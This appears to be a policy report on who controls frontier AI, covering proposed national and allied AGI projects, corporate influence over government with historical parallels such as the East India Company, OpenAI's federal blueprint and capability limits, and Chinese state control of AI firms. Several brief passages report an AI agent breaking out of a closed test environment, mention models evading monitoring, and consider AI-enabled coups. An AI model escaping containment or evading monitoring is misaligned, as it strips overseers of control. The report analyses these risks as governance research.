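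These are good protections against an accident, but they do much less against a President who wants to misuse a model that works perfectly, because the board would judge only technical safety and leave strategic uses to the wider government. Hastings-Woodhouse says the danger of concentrated power deserves serious consideration but leaves it outside her study. She does want a plan for responding to a coup within the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a group of scientists, but it would be less useful against the President, who commands the military.

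### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would include allied governments and keep the companies as partners. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes starting with a single jointly funded computing cluster in the United States. If its first frontier model succeeded, the partners would buy each new generation of chips and build a larger cluster. They would eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects by getting the best chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models or adapt its models.

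Belfield considers giving each country a vote, but he expects the US to refuse because it could be outvoted. More likely, the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult the other countries. They could still object or leave, which he thinks would matter because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, and the allies' money and researchers. A surprise attack on China would also be harder to plan if several governments had to know about it.

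The threat to leave is weaker than it looks. Belfield notes that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection. A company could easily leave the pilot, but once the partnership bought all the best chips, leaving would mean losing access to them. Belfield acknowledges that this last step would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and he wants Congress and the courts to oversee it. He still considers the partnership less prone to misuse than a private project, and a purely national project the most prone of the three.

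### Companies with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom would leave AGI development with one or more corporations and encourage people and governments around the world to buy their shares. Rival powers such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country, although shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules. The US government could still block a dangerous model or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

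Governments can break promises, so Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other countries could seize them in return. Another idea is a remote switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and American data centres would keep running only while at least four of them sent a regular signal. It would then take at least six countries withholding their signals to shut the data centres down. The weakness is that the United States would physically control the buildings, so the switch would have to be very hard to remove.

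Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 worldwide even if every American had an equal stake, because about 96 per cent of humanity would have none. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. These figures reflect how money would be distributed more than how control would be. As he notes, three large asset managers cast about a quarter of the votes in big American companies.

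Bostrom's model allows for a merger. He is neutral between one company and several, and in the single-company version the government could waive antitrust law and let its preferred company buy the others. He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly. The company might then need an oversight board that included government officials, similar to the committee in AI 2027.

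| Design | Who can stop a decision | Who can see inside | What an outsider can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised US project | The President, the board and, briefly, any technical worker | The board and auditors; Congress through reports | Very little once the project controls the chips |
| Allied partnership | The US government | The US government; allies and partner companies in part | Allies can withhold money, staff and chipmaking equipment |
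| Open global investment | The company's board; the US government by law | Directors; regulators and shareholders in part | Investors can sell; customers can switch if there are several companies |

Bostrom's model with several companies gives outsiders the most opportunity to refuse and keeps his "dual veto" for company and state. Hastings-Woodhouse's project has the best internal checks, because a researcher who saw a dangerous result could stop the work within minutes, whereas a shareholder might never hear about it.

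### Would one project concentrate power?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought, a research group, stresses that it is very unsure, but says nobody should be confident that a merger would do more good than harm.

Its main argument is that rival companies keep a check on one another. A rival's staff can recognise misconduct that outsiders would miss, and rivals gain from exposing it. Without rivals, a few insiders could more easily give an AI a secret loyalty. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, while a single project could keep them for itself. Because there is only one President, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several competing projects would.

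The events of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop its competitors from accepting the Defense Department's terms, but it did bring the dispute before the public and the courts. That would be unlikely if Anthropic's leaders worked for the same project as everyone else. The warning to officials about Fable 5 also reportedly came from another company, Amazon.

A possible reply is that a merger would change little, because AI is already so expensive that only a few companies can compete. Forethought answers that a second project can still be profitable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Going from four companies to one also matters more than going from forty to four, because a customer or employee whom one company turns away can try another as long as more than one exists.

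The best argument for a merger is that it would stop companies from racing each other. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's own safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. Forethought thinks regulation could achieve much of this, and adds that companies also compete to look safe. It may be too optimistic about regulation, since regulators would have to understand several fast-moving projects at once.

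The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. More compute could give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and American politicians who had set up a project to beat China would find it difficult to tell voters that it was stopping.

The other main argument for a merger is security. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't keep out Chinese intelligence if China makes stealing its models a top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company already. If so, a merger could make things worse at first, because a spy in one company might gain access to the work of all of them. The government's own record is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Energy Department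 between 2010 and 2014, and notes that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes nuclear weapons parts.

Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. The project would therefore do more to keep models from terrorists and small states than from China. The government could also help several companies meet the same security standards without merging them.

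Aschenbrenner responds to the worry about power by arguing that public institutions control dangerous weapons better than private ones do. Americans, he says, rely on courts, elections and generals who would refuse illegal orders, and nobody proposes to make nuclear weapons safer by giving several companies their own arsenals. By contrast, he argues, the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

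Aschenbrenner is right that public law is stronger than a company charter. But generals can stop an order by refusing it only if the President needs them to carry it out. He notes that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A President in charge of the same AI might not need the generals either.

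### The Manhattan Project and its laboratories

The Manhattan Project is a limited precedent for a merger because there was no private bomb industry to merge in 1942. The Army hired companies and universities to do new work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which J. Robert Oppenheimer directed. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for a fee of one dollar, but companies with valuable AI businesses would demand much more.

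The Manhattan Project is a better guide to what happens inside a secret project. In 1945 the Interim Committee, a civilian body that advised the President on nuclear energy, consulted four physicists, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. In the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, other scientists opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, but they failed to prevent it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that several scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. Despite the secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

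Britain's experience should also worry allies who are thinking of joining an American AI project, because their leverage may not last once the United States has what it needs. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner offers as a model, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Britain contributed research and scientists. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most of the cooperation, and the British had to build their own bomb.

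The same act shows how a government can bar work outside its own project by law. It gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Contractors continued to run the laboratories, and companies still may not possess a finished nuclear weapon.

In 1952 the US Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for work and could check each other's designs. An AI project could similarly keep two rival teams, which would help catch technical mistakes. Having two teams would do less to stop abuse, because both would answer to the same officials.

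Oppenheimer's case shows what can happen to an expert who disagrees with those officials. In 1949 he chaired the advisory committee that recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission voted four to one to take away his security clearance, a day before it was due to expire. The charges included his opposition to the bomb, but also his past Communist associations and a lie he had told security officers, so the decision wasn't simply a punishment for his advice. In 2022, 55 years after he died, the Energy Department cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

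After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer could still work as a physicist at Princeton, but an AI researcher who lost a clearance after a merger would have no other frontier company to join. The researcher would probably also have little chance in court, since American judges rarely question the merits of clearance decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse's anonymous dissent channel would help, but in a team of a few hundred people, colleagues could often guess who had complained.

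## Companies that take over the work of government

A company can gain power over public decisions without merging with a government, because officials come to rely on what it sells. This usually happens in three steps. A government buys a service because a company can do the work better or sooner. The government's own experts then retire or leave, and it has little reason to replace them. After some years, nobody in the department can judge the supplier's advice, so officials accept the supplier's view of what they need and how to provide it.

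The right to make a decision passes from a government department to its supplier when officials start to defer to the supplier, often only in practice, since a minister still signs the decision. Buying the service doesn't transfer this right, because the department still chooses what it wants and can cancel. Losing its own experts doesn't either, although it makes cancelling much more expensive. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, a supplier that can judge nine in ten decisions settles 36 per cent of them when officials can judge six in ten, and 72 per cent when officials can judge only two in ten, under the same contract.

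The US Coast Guard went further and wrote the supplier's role into the contract. In 2002 it had too few people to manage the replacement of its old ships and aircraft, so it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to run the programme. The joint venture had a large say in what the Coast Guard bought, including from its own parent companies. It lengthened eight patrol boats, but their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight in 2006. The next year the Coast Guard took back the lead role and began hiring more staff. A government can therefore undo this kind of dependence, but it is easier when the failure is obvious.

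US law partly limits how much government work companies can take over. A 1998 statute reserves "inherently governmental" work for government employees, and under guidance from 2011, agencies should keep enough skilled staff to control their contractors. But contractors may still give advice, and these rules can't ensure that officials are able to disagree with it.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best-known case of a company that governed. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it was a political body long before it conquered large territories. In the seventeenth century it already collected taxes, ran courts, coined money and fought wars from settlements such as Madras and Bombay.

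Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), explain why rulers let companies govern. European states wanted trade and influence on the other side of the world but couldn't afford to build the fleets, forts and offices. England therefore had no experts in India to lose, and the Crown openly gave a company the right to make decisions there, in a charter. The US government is in a partly similar position with frontier AI, because no US agency has ever trained a model that matches the companies' best.

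In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, expected it to yield about £1.65 million a year after costs. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. By the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000 men, which William Dalrymple says in *The Anarchy* (2019) was twice the size of Britain's.

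British ministers soon wanted a share of the Company's revenue, and in 1767 it agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. This gave the government a reason to tolerate how the Company raised the money. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor there, reported in 1772 that the Company had nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. Parliament intervened only when the Company ran out of cash and asked for a loan.

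The British government lent the East India Company £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act put Bengal under a governor-general and four councillors, who decided by majority vote, and set up a royal court in Calcutta. The company's directors in London also had to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue, war and government.

On the new council, three members sent from Britain voted together against Hastings, now governor-general, until one of them died in 1776. They restrained him but also made it hard to govern. In 1775 the Company's officials in Bombay started a war without Bengal's approval. The court was a serious check for only a few years. After it clashed with the council, Parliament barred it in 1781 from hearing cases about tax collection or the council's official acts.

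### What the Board of Control restrained

Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a joint system that lasted for more than 70 years. A Board of Control, made up of government ministers and other royal advisers, could direct everything the Company did in India concerning war, government and revenue. The Company's directors kept control of its trade and most appointments. They usually drafted the orders to India, and the Board could rewrite them. For secret matters such as war and diplomacy, the Board sent its orders through a committee of no more than three directors, who weren't allowed to tell the others.

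Shareholders lost most of their influence because they could no longer overturn a decision the Board had approved. The directors could still resist. In 1788 they refused to pay for extra royal regiments in India, and Pitt had to pass another act to make them pay. In 1844 they recalled a governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, whom the cabinet wanted to keep. By the six-right test, the two sides had not completely fused, since each could sometimes refuse the other and survive.

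This system restrained the Company's finances and made it harder for its employees to get rich through private deals, but it did much less to restrain conquest. Parliament declared in the 1784 Act that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless conquered Mysore and went to war with the Marathas, the strongest power left in India. A letter from London took around six months to arrive, so his superiors often had to respond to wars that had already begun, and the directors objected mainly once they had to pay for them.

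Neither the East India Company nor the British government had much reason to stop the opium trade. The Company had a monopoly on opium in Bengal, and the proceeds helped it buy Chinese tea, on which the British Treasury charged heavy duties. Indians paid for the Company's army and government but had no seat among its directors or on the Board of Control. The Company and the British government therefore checked each other less well when both gained at the expense of people outside the arrangement than when one of them stood to lose money.

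The British state slowly took over from the East India Company. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813. In 1833 it stopped the Company's commercial business, leaving it only the job of governing, and guaranteed shareholders a yearly dividend of 10.5 per cent from Indian taxes. The Crown took over the Company's territories and army after the great rebellion of 1857, and the Company dissolved in 1874. Parliament had always been able to end the charter, but it took more than 80 years after the Regulating Act to remove the Company from government.

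### AI companies in defence and intelligence

The US armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to buy the service. The National Security Agency, for example, has reportedly used Mythos. Trump gave the heaviest users of Anthropic's models six months to replace them, which suggests that switching is slow but possible.

There is less evidence that officials have started to defer to AI companies, and the Defense Department's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests the opposite. The Cairo Review predicts that dependence will make governments more demanding, because a state is less likely to accept a supplier's veto once a model becomes indispensable. It also predicts that if a company, its employees or its cloud contracts blocked defence work, officials would look for legal powers to make the work go ahead. On this view, a company that does too much of the state's work is more likely to lose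 its independence than to take over.

This argument is convincing for open disputes about access, because a general notices when a supplier refuses. It is weaker for everyday advice. If an agency asks a model which of 500 software flaws matter most, and its analysts have time to check only 20, the agency will mostly rely on the model's ranking. The company shapes that ranking through training, even if it does not want any particular answer, and a buyer without its own experts would struggle to notice a bias. Competition helps, because an agency can put the same question to models from different companies, and the Defense Department has contracts with several.

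Cloud providers can also take on public work without a contract for it, as Amazon reportedly did when it warned officials about Fable 5.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, who holds the same job at Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time on technology while keeping their civilian jobs.

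The Army can gain from this because it lacks people who know how to build such systems and can't match what they earn elsewhere. Advisers in uniform also come under military law, unlike ordinary consultants. But an executive who helps the Army decide what technology it needs may be describing what his own company sells. The Army said it would keep the officers away from decisions about their employers' business, but it is hard to do so completely. For example, an adviser could recommend that the Army use more AI agents without mentioning OpenAI.

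Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In August the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which combined 75 existing contracts. Neither is good evidence of favouritism, because contracts of this size take months to prepare. A different office awarded OpenAI's contract, and Anthropic, Google and xAI soon received similar ones although they had no executives in the unit.

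The four advise the Army and don't command, so their commissions don't give them the power to make its decisions. The commissions would matter more if the Army let its own technical staff shrink and had nobody left to question the advice.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

Companies can also influence public decisions by drafting the rules that will govern them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is a full design for federal regulation, published on 2 June 2026, when Congress was looking for such a plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*, OpenAI's proposal appeared alongside a bipartisan draft law from two House members, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

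Many of the proposals would put real burdens on OpenAI. Large developers would have to pay for an independent audit every year, report serious safety incidents, protect their model weights and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Outside assessors would regularly examine each company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, would become permanent, with its own budget, faster hiring and access to classified computers. A stronger testing body would make officials less dependent on what the companies tell them.

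Once the centre was ready, the most capable models would need a federal evaluation before public release. The centre could only recommend changes; OpenAI said its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

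The deadline prevents a slow agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But it also means that developers face less scrutiny when the agency is short of experts. Suppose the centre can evaluate four models in the time allowed and companies submit six. Two then reach the public without a completed federal evaluation, and nobody has decided that they are safe. Extending the deadline for the most worrying models would reduce this problem.

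The blueprint would also have Congress write the main requirements of state frontier safety laws into federal law, then override state laws that cover the same risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but those states could no longer act if the federal rules turned out to be too weak.

OpenAI states that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The statement may well be sincere, and anyone may send Congress a proposal. Companies also know things about their models that legislators need to hear. But Congress may have too few experts to write a serious alternative to OpenAI's proposal, and most of the debate would then be about amending it.

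Political spending adds to this influence. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some ideas in OpenAI's April policy paper, including auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes industry-friendly policies. A legislator deciding whether to go beyond the company's proposal would have to consider how the decision could affect their re-election, as well as the arguments for it.

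### Who sets the limit on capability?

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders went beyond rules for releasing models and proposed limits on how capable AI should become. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, began by arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by a common measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text.

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the "loss", and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gave it one in six would have a perplexity of 6. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors see where the company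 stood.

Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the policy in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Constantin also reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, and that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

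Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, shared Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on common measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 set out his three objections in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The main drawback of a limit based on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards to teach it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal capability score was 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

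Kaplan also warns that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so meet the limit while giving up almost nothing. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Alongside loss, he would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

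This exchange shows rivals checking each other. Anthropic had the data and expertise to find a serious flaw within two weeks, and a reason to publish it. Few government offices could have done the same. But the question the two companies debated affects everyone, and most people able to follow the details work for them or for a handful of similar companies.

The proposal doesn't take a decision away from any government, because no government sets such a limit. A voluntary agreement could also start much sooner than a law or treaty. The danger is that legislators later adopt whatever the companies have agreed, since the measurements, thresholds and testing methods will already exist. Constantin reports OpenAI's view that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If so, someone outside the companies needs to be able to tell when a model's loss has been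 made to look worse than it is.

### What firms gain when they shape the rules

The best-known evidence on this comes from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, when governments were rewriting their laws and redistributing property. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) use "state capture" for cases where firms shape laws and regulations by privately paying officials, and "influence" for cases where firms shape them without paying. They use "administrative corruption" for cases where firms bribe officials to bend existing rules.

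Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* uses a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. The firms were a random sample with quotas for size and ownership, usually 125 to 150 per country but 550 in Russia. Interviewers asked managers or owners face to face whether private payments to parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly affected their firm. Hellman and Kaufmann also identified "captor" firms, which had made such payments themselves.

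Hellman and Kaufmann report in *State Capture in Transition*, their later evidence to a South African inquiry, that captor firms in countries with a lot of capture grew more than twice as fast as other firms. The captor firms were also more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. In countries with little capture, paying brought few advantages.

Everyone else did worse, and Hellman and colleagues estimate that widespread capture reduced the growth of the whole business sector by about ten percentage points over three years. They also estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce the extent of capture by 15 to 30 percentage points.

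These figures don't prove that capture caused the captors' growth, since firms that were already growing fast had more money for bribes. Managers may also have lied about illegal payments. OpenAI published its blueprint, so the study's findings on bribery don't apply to it.

The findings on influence are more relevant. Large, established firms with formal ties to the state tended to have influence without paying for it. They also had more secure property rights and grew faster. Many were state-owned or had been until recently, so the comparison with a young American company is loose, though it is closer if the government becomes a shareholder.

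Researchers also disagree about whether capture requires a bribe. *State Capture Analysis*, a later World Bank paper, defines capture as any use of private power to shape policy for a narrow interest, though it says evidence on the economic costs is still limited. Hellman and Kaufmann add that lobbying and campaign donations can produce capture legally, because those who have captured the rules help decide what is legal. Under this broader definition, a company's good intentions matter less than whether its competitors, customers and critics can also get the rules changed.

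OpenAI has proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier models that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The rule is reasonable, but it could favour established firms. If evaluators had a long queue, a new developer could release its model to the public after the deadline but couldn't sell it to the government. Certified private assessors would help if there were enough of them and a new company could afford one.

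### What the state keeps

An AI company in 2026 is much weaker against its government than the East India Company was. It has no army or power to tax, and its headquarters and many of its data centres are where the police can reach them. Courts can enforce laws against it, and Congress can tax it or refuse to buy from it. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. A court would probably revoke a large company's charter only in an extreme case, and the staff and model weights would still exist afterwards.

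Advanced AI could weaken some of these powers more than others. Forethought's argument that a state can monitor and seize a private company depends on officials knowing what the company has built. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), written mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues doubt that officials will know. They expect companies to use their most capable systems internally first, and perhaps never release them, because a company can extend its lead by keeping AI that speeds up its research to itself. The company could then accumulate economic and political power without outsiders noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

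The police and the army are harder for a company to bypass. The coup that Aschenbrenner fears from a chief executive would require AI far more capable than today's. A company could take power less dramatically if the police and army came to depend on its models. A chief executive might also leave a president in office and govern through him.

Collecting taxes and running courts depend less on knowing what is inside a data centre. A company can hide a model more easily than tens of billions of dollars in sales, and a judge can order the company to produce documents. Firms can also threaten these institutions without AI by paying to influence courts and parliaments, an older danger that the capture survey measured.

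Stix and colleagues propose that companies give selected officials information about their internal systems before using them widely. They suggest that the government could offer energy and better security in return. Such a deal would help officials notice a dangerous build-up of power only if the government employed people who could understand the information.

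## State direction of AI companies in China and the Gulf

In China and the Gulf monarchies, governments already have close ties to the leading AI companies, so these countries provide some evidence of what fusion does. The Chinese government can stop a company from doing almost anything, but it mostly lets founders run their own laboratories. In Abu Dhabi, one man has been both national security adviser and chairman of the main AI company.

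### The tools of Chinese control

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. Each company first tests its own model, which under the national standard must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. By late 2025 the regulator had registered more than 600 services.

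Registration lets officials block a model's public release and influence its Spec, because they decide which answers are acceptable. It doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a company could build a much more capable system for its own research without registering it.

Chinese officials also influence compute. According to The Cairo Review, they are pushing state-owned companies to invest in computing platforms, and the latest five-year plan covers compute leasing and national "monitoring and dispatch". They also advise companies on which chips to use. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. The model was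 late, but there were no reports that officials punished the company.

The influence of Communist Party committees is harder to assess. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three party members work, and company law requires firms to support it. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but its formal role in private companies is weaker. In 2015, the party told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, found that about 6 per cent of listed private companies did the same without having to, and that politically connected companies were more likely to do so. Some owners therefore seem to use the party's presence to show loyalty, but charters can't show whether a committee has ever changed a decision.

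Chinese officials can also make it hard for people to leave. In March 2025, the press reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports.

### Golden shares in practice

Golden shares spread through the Chinese internet industry after 2017, when the regulator ordered online news services to adopt a "special management" system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*. Asia Fund Managers reports that a state-backed investor typically buys 1 per cent of a company and can nominate directors.

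In April 2020, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of Weimeng, the unit that holds the main licences of the social media platform Weibo. The stake came with one of three board seats and a veto over some decisions about content and financing. A 2021 listing document on HKEXnews shows that four employees of Weibo or its parent company own the other 99 per cent. The state's stake did not give Weibo the privileges of a state company. In its annual report for 2025, Weibo says Weimeng can't get an online video licence, partly because the state neither owns nor controls it.

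Officials hoped that golden shares would let them settle disagreements inside companies. In *China's golden tech grab* (Oman Observer, 2022), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang contrasts this with the case of Didi, a ride-hailing company. In 2021 Didi ignored the regulator's advice to review its cybersecurity before selling shares in New York. The regulator announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually had to leave the New York exchange. A state director might have vetoed the listing. But Zhang doubts that golden shares protect companies, because most regulation concerns everyday operations that never reach the board and Chinese agencies compete with one another.

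Weibo's experience is weak evidence against the worry that a state will go easy on a company it partly owns. The regulator helped set up the fund behind Weibo's state shareholder, yet it fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021. The evidence is weak because the fines totalled only about $2 million and the state had very little money at stake in its 1 per cent holding.

### State money in DeepSeek

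Chinese technology companies now get most of their investment from the state. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the private-equity commitments that one Chinese data provider tracked in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). These investors include city governments as well as national funds. In March 2025, investors backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a leading AI company.

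DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money for years. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a state chip fund would lead the company's first outside investment round. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang ended up leading the round himself, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan.

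The terms kept Liang in control. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. Only the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly, with voting rights and the right to sell at any time, according to The Standard's *China’s DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Reuters could not verify these details.

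The state fund paid 1 billion yuan for its stake in DeepSeek, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, that would buy about 0.25 per cent of the company, too little to outvote Liang on anything. But the fund can ask questions as a shareholder, and other investors would notice if it sold. Officials would rely on their regulatory powers, not the fund's votes, to stop DeepSeek from doing something.

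The state's share may have grown since then. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that analysts expected the company to go public soon.

*Do State-Owned Enterprises Have Worse Corporate Governance?* scored the charters of 297 randomly chosen listed Chinese companies and found that those in which the central government controlled more than 30 per cent of the shares favoured minority shareholders more than private companies did. This suggests that state ownership isn't always worse for other investors, although the study measured only the terms of charters, and companies may behave differently. At DeepSeek, the founder rather than the state denied outside investors a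 vote.

### The Manus order

Manus, whose staff built its AI agent in Beijing and Wuhan, tried to leave the Chinese system. It moved to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company for $2 billion. China's planning agency opened a security review the next month. The authorities have barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China since March 2026, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

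On 27 April the agency cancelled the deal in a one-line statement that cited "laws and regulations" without naming any (quoted in Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). The sale appeared to have closed already, but Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and began to unwind the purchase (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). Early investors planned to buy the company back, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). By September its founders were running it independently again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

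The Chinese government had leverage over both Meta and Manus, although neither had its headquarters in China. It could keep Manus's founders in the country, and Chinese advertisers brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, nine times the price of Manus. No court reviewed the order in public. Meta probably decided that a legal fight would cost more than Manus was worth.

The order stopped Meta from buying Manus, but China may lose future companies as a result. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, as saying founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". A founder who might want to sell to a foreign buyer now has a good reason to start abroad. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders, though it is too early to measure how many will leave.

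### Why the Chinese government steers

The Cairo Review argues that China will continue to steer its AI companies and is unlikely to seize them. Officials can already influence a company through licences, data rules, purchasing and compute, so they would gain little from owning it. Seizure could also weaken the company, a risk the article calls a "paradox of control". The best companies need elite engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. If the best researchers left, or had to spend their time reporting to bureaucrats, the company could fall behind even with more state compute.

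Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why this could happen even if nobody leaves. In it, subordinates put less effort into finding good options when a superior is more likely to overrule them. Suppose officials can judge two in ten decisions and researchers nine in ten. At least one group then understands the decision 92 per cent of the time. If officials study the work closely enough to judge six in ten, but the discouraged researchers now judge only four in ten, that figure falls to 76 per cent, even though officials control more of the decisions.

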